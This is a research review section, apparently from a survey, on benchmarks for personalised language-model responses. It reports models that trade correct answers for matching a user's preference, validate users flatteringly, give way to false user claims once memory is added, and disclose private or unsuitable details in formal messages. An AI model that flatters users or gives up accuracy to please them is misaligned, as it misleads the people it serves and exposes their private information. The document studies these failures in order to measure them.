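An evaluator that could predict exactly how each user would rate any response would still approve some bad ones, because people can only rate what they notice, and they sometimes like what does them no good. A user may give top marks to a clear, friendly answer about a tax form that gives the wrong deadline. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may enjoy hearing that the friend was to blame. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which such flattery made people surer that they had behaved well and less willing to repair the relationship.

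### Correct answers lost to a preference

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested whether preferences make models less accurate. They took about 7,200 multiple-choice questions with known answers and added a preference that should affect only the presentation, such as a wish for context and background. Their main measure is:

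breakage rate = correct answers that became wrong / all answers that were correct without the preference

Across fourteen models, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-4.1 to 26.3% for Mistral-7B. In one case, a model correctly answered that a cat can die only once. When the user wanted context and background, the same model instead chose "A cat has nine lives" as its answer and then explained the saying. A user who likes background might well prefer the second response.

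The breakage rate counts losses but not gains, since a preference can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Okite and colleagues report a second measure, of how much the two sets of correct answers overlap, from which the gains can be calculated. All figures below are percentages of the answers that were correct without a preference:

| Model | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
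| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 16.0 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | −13.6 |

For three of these five models, overall accuracy hardly changed, although many individual answers did. Some correct answers were probably lost simply because the prompt changed. When the researchers supplied five preferences unrelated to the question, such as one for vegan skincare, Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5% of its correct answers, almost exactly as many as with a relevant preference. A run with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the loss is due to personalisation. Mistral-7B's net loss is harder to dismiss, and on the APM benchmark, adapting an answer's style could also reduce accuracy.

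To prevent these errors, Okite and colleagues propose Pref-Aligner, in which the model first answers without seeing the preference. A second prompt then gives the model that answer and the preference, with an instruction to edit the answer only if the preference is relevant. This cut Llama-3.3-70B's breakage rate from 5.6% to 1.1%.

The paper reports an average improvement of 25% in a combined error rate, which counts a response as a failure if it is wrong or doesn't follow the preference. But the full results show that the method raised this rate for some models, including Qwen3-8B. That model's breakage rate fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while the share of its responses that didn't follow the preference rose from 7.2% to 26.1%. Measuring only accuracy or only personal fit would have shown just one of these changes.

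### Emotional support and independent judgment

Kelley and Riedl separate two things that flattery tends to combine. Emotional alignment covers warmth, validation and deference. Epistemic independence is a model's willingness to keep its own view of the facts or of the user's situation. They gave nine models questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, which described the user's age, work, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini then compared each personalised response with the generic one. A result of 50% means that personalisation made no difference:

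| Personalised response showed more... | Personal advice | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The moral questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose cases where the top comment blamed the person asking. Personalisation made the answers gentler but didn't change how they assigned responsibility. In personal advice, the models became warmer and more likely to challenge how users described their problems. In debates, where the models acted as peers, personalised responses were more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons.

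The longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the debate result. With one model, Qwen3-235B, neutral text had no significant effect, while demographic facts alone made the response more open in 84% of comparisons after the user disagreed.

In ten-round debates, a user persona alone didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often unless the simulated user also argued from personal experience. Arguing from experience changes the user's arguments as well as what the model knows about the user, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, and a model may reasonably give weight to someone's experience.

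All of these comparisons depend on an LLM judge, and earlier sections showed that visible personalisation can sway such judges. The advice results are especially hard to interpret. If a response attributes a user's money worries to a lack of conscientiousness, the judge may score it as challenging the user's framing when it has only applied a stereotype. Kelley and Riedl also acknowledge that users may take a warm, hedged answer as agreement even if its content disagrees with them.

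In another set of 250 scenarios, a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, one user wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts. The extreme plan could score higher on the user's rating today, and the cautious one on their health next year. The designers decided that the goal should take priority. But a real user might knowingly accept some risk of injury to train harder, so an evaluator can't assume that the immediate preference is a mistake.

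### Using memory where it does not belong

RPEval, the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tests whether models can ignore a preference when it doesn't apply. Given one preference and a request, the model must choose whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. The four models tested were correct between 6% of the time (Qwen2.5-7B) and 38% (DeepSeek-V3), even though the prompt told them to consider whether the preference applied.

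The smallest model did worst in this test, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The written answers fit that conclusion better. In those, Qwen2.5-7B correctly ignored the preference in 38% of cases, and the other three models did so in 2% to 8%. But Qwen2.5-7B also failed in about a third of the cases where a preference should have dominated, so it may use preferences less overall.

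RPEval attributes the errors to attraction bias, the tendency to reuse wording from the prompt. In the earlier example of the sociable user with the moody cat, the researchers picked out irrelevant words from the stored note, such as "reunion" and "lively", and measured how likely the model was to write them. Their probability was close to zero without the note and much higher with it. Attraction bias is a plausible cause of the party-themed suggestions, but the evidence is one example with hand-picked words. The bias also doesn't directly explain the errors in the first test, where the model only had to choose a label.

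Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured over-use in complete memory systems. Their 1,700 questions test for irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetitive answers. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without it. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, alongside its scores on LoCoMo, a separate test of recall from long conversations:

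| Memory system | Recall | Avoiding over-use |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
| MEMOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

MEMOS is the best of the four memory systems at recall and the second worst at avoiding over-use. The model without memory is by far the best at avoiding over-use because it has no personal details to misuse, so a high score on this test is not evidence of good personalisation. The repetition measure is also debatable, because it penalises similar answers whether or not the user minds them. The results on factual agreement are more worrying, because GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting users' false statements fell from 81 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

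Some misuse affects how other people see the user. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, had models write formal messages for invented users, to recipients such as a tax official or a bank. Each user had five stored preferences about style, and human annotators decided which of them suited each message. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" because the user liked a humorous tone. The table gives the share of suitable and unsuitable preferences that each model applied, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to be selective:

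| Model | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable, selective prompt | Unsuitable, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply suitable preferences more often also consistently apply unsuitable ones more often. The results for these four models don't support a consistent link, because the models differ by at most 1.4 points on suitable preferences but by up to 45 points on unsuitable ones. Gemini's large improvement with the selective prompt also suggests that it could often identify unsuitable preferences but still applied them by default.

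BenchPreS adapts its data from CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues that tests whether models disclose private facts. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, CIMemories pairs detailed synthetic profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan, and labels whether sharing each fact would be appropriate. Medical history, for example, doesn't belong in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a worst-case violation rate of 69% for frontier models on this benchmark. A user who skims a persuasive draft could rate it highly without noticing the disclosure, and may never see the message at all if an assistant sends it automatically.

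### Separate scores or limits on fit

A preference score already captures some of these problems. If a user finds a reference to their hobbies irritating, their rating reflects that, and a separate penalty would count the same fault twice. The score misses the harm when the user doesn't notice the fault, enjoys it, or learns of the harm only after rating the response.

Evaluators can report such harms separately from personal fit. A developer can then see whether a system misunderstands its users or understands them but gets the facts wrong. Separate scores also allow for disagreement about how serious each harm is. For example, a user may knowingly want a joke in a letter to the bank, or want the bank to know about an illness that explains a missed payment. However, people may ignore the extra scores. If a developer trains a system to maximise personal fit alone, reporting flattery separately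 won't stop the system from learning to flatter.

The alternative is to let these harms limit what counts as fit, so that a wrong answer gets no credit for matching the user's style. Guan and colleagues, in their survey, lean this way when they treat honesty and harmlessness as boundaries within which a system may adapt. The combined error rate used by Okite and colleagues applies such a limit to each response. It changes the order of these four models:

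| Model | Follows the preference | Stays correct | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 89.2% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.6% | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.6% | 88.5% | 82.7% |

Gemma-2-9B ranks first and GPT-4o-mini last when models are scored only on following preferences. If a response must also be correct, Llama-3.3-70B moves from third to first and Qwen3-32B falls from second to last. Scoring preference-following and correctness separately doesn't give a complete ranking. Gemma-2-9B beats Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o-mini on both, but the choice between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B depends on how much accuracy matters. The scores cover only questions that each model answered correctly without a preference, so errors a model would have made anyway don't lower its score.

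A limit can also apply to a whole system, and the ranking may then depend on where the developer sets it. Suppose a developer ranks the four models in BenchPreS by how many suitable preferences they apply, but excludes any that applies more than 50% of the unsuitable ones. With the ordinary prompt, only GPT-5.2 qualifies. At 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also qualifies and ranks first by 0.6 points. Yoon and colleagues avoid a cut-off by subtracting the rate for unsuitable preferences from the rate for suitable ones, which puts GPT-5.2 first with the ordinary prompt and Gemini 3 Pro first with the selective one. But with subtraction, a suitable format elsewhere can offset an unsuitable joke.

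Limits also depend on detecting harm reliably, which judges often fail to do when a response misuses the user's history. Suppose 5% of responses contain a serious fault, and a checker catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the good responses. It will flag 13.5% of all responses, and only about 30% of those will be faulty. If a flag reduces the fit score to zero, most of the responses given a zero will be good ones. If harm is scored separately, the false alarms will distort the harm estimate but not the measure of personal fit.

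A limit is easiest to justify when the evaluator can check the fault against something other than opinion, such as a known answer or a user's explicit instruction not to share a fact. It is hardest to justify for flattery, because conceding a point to the user may be fair-minded in a debate but harmful in advice about a quarrel. A single threshold would be too strict for the debate or too lenient for the advice.
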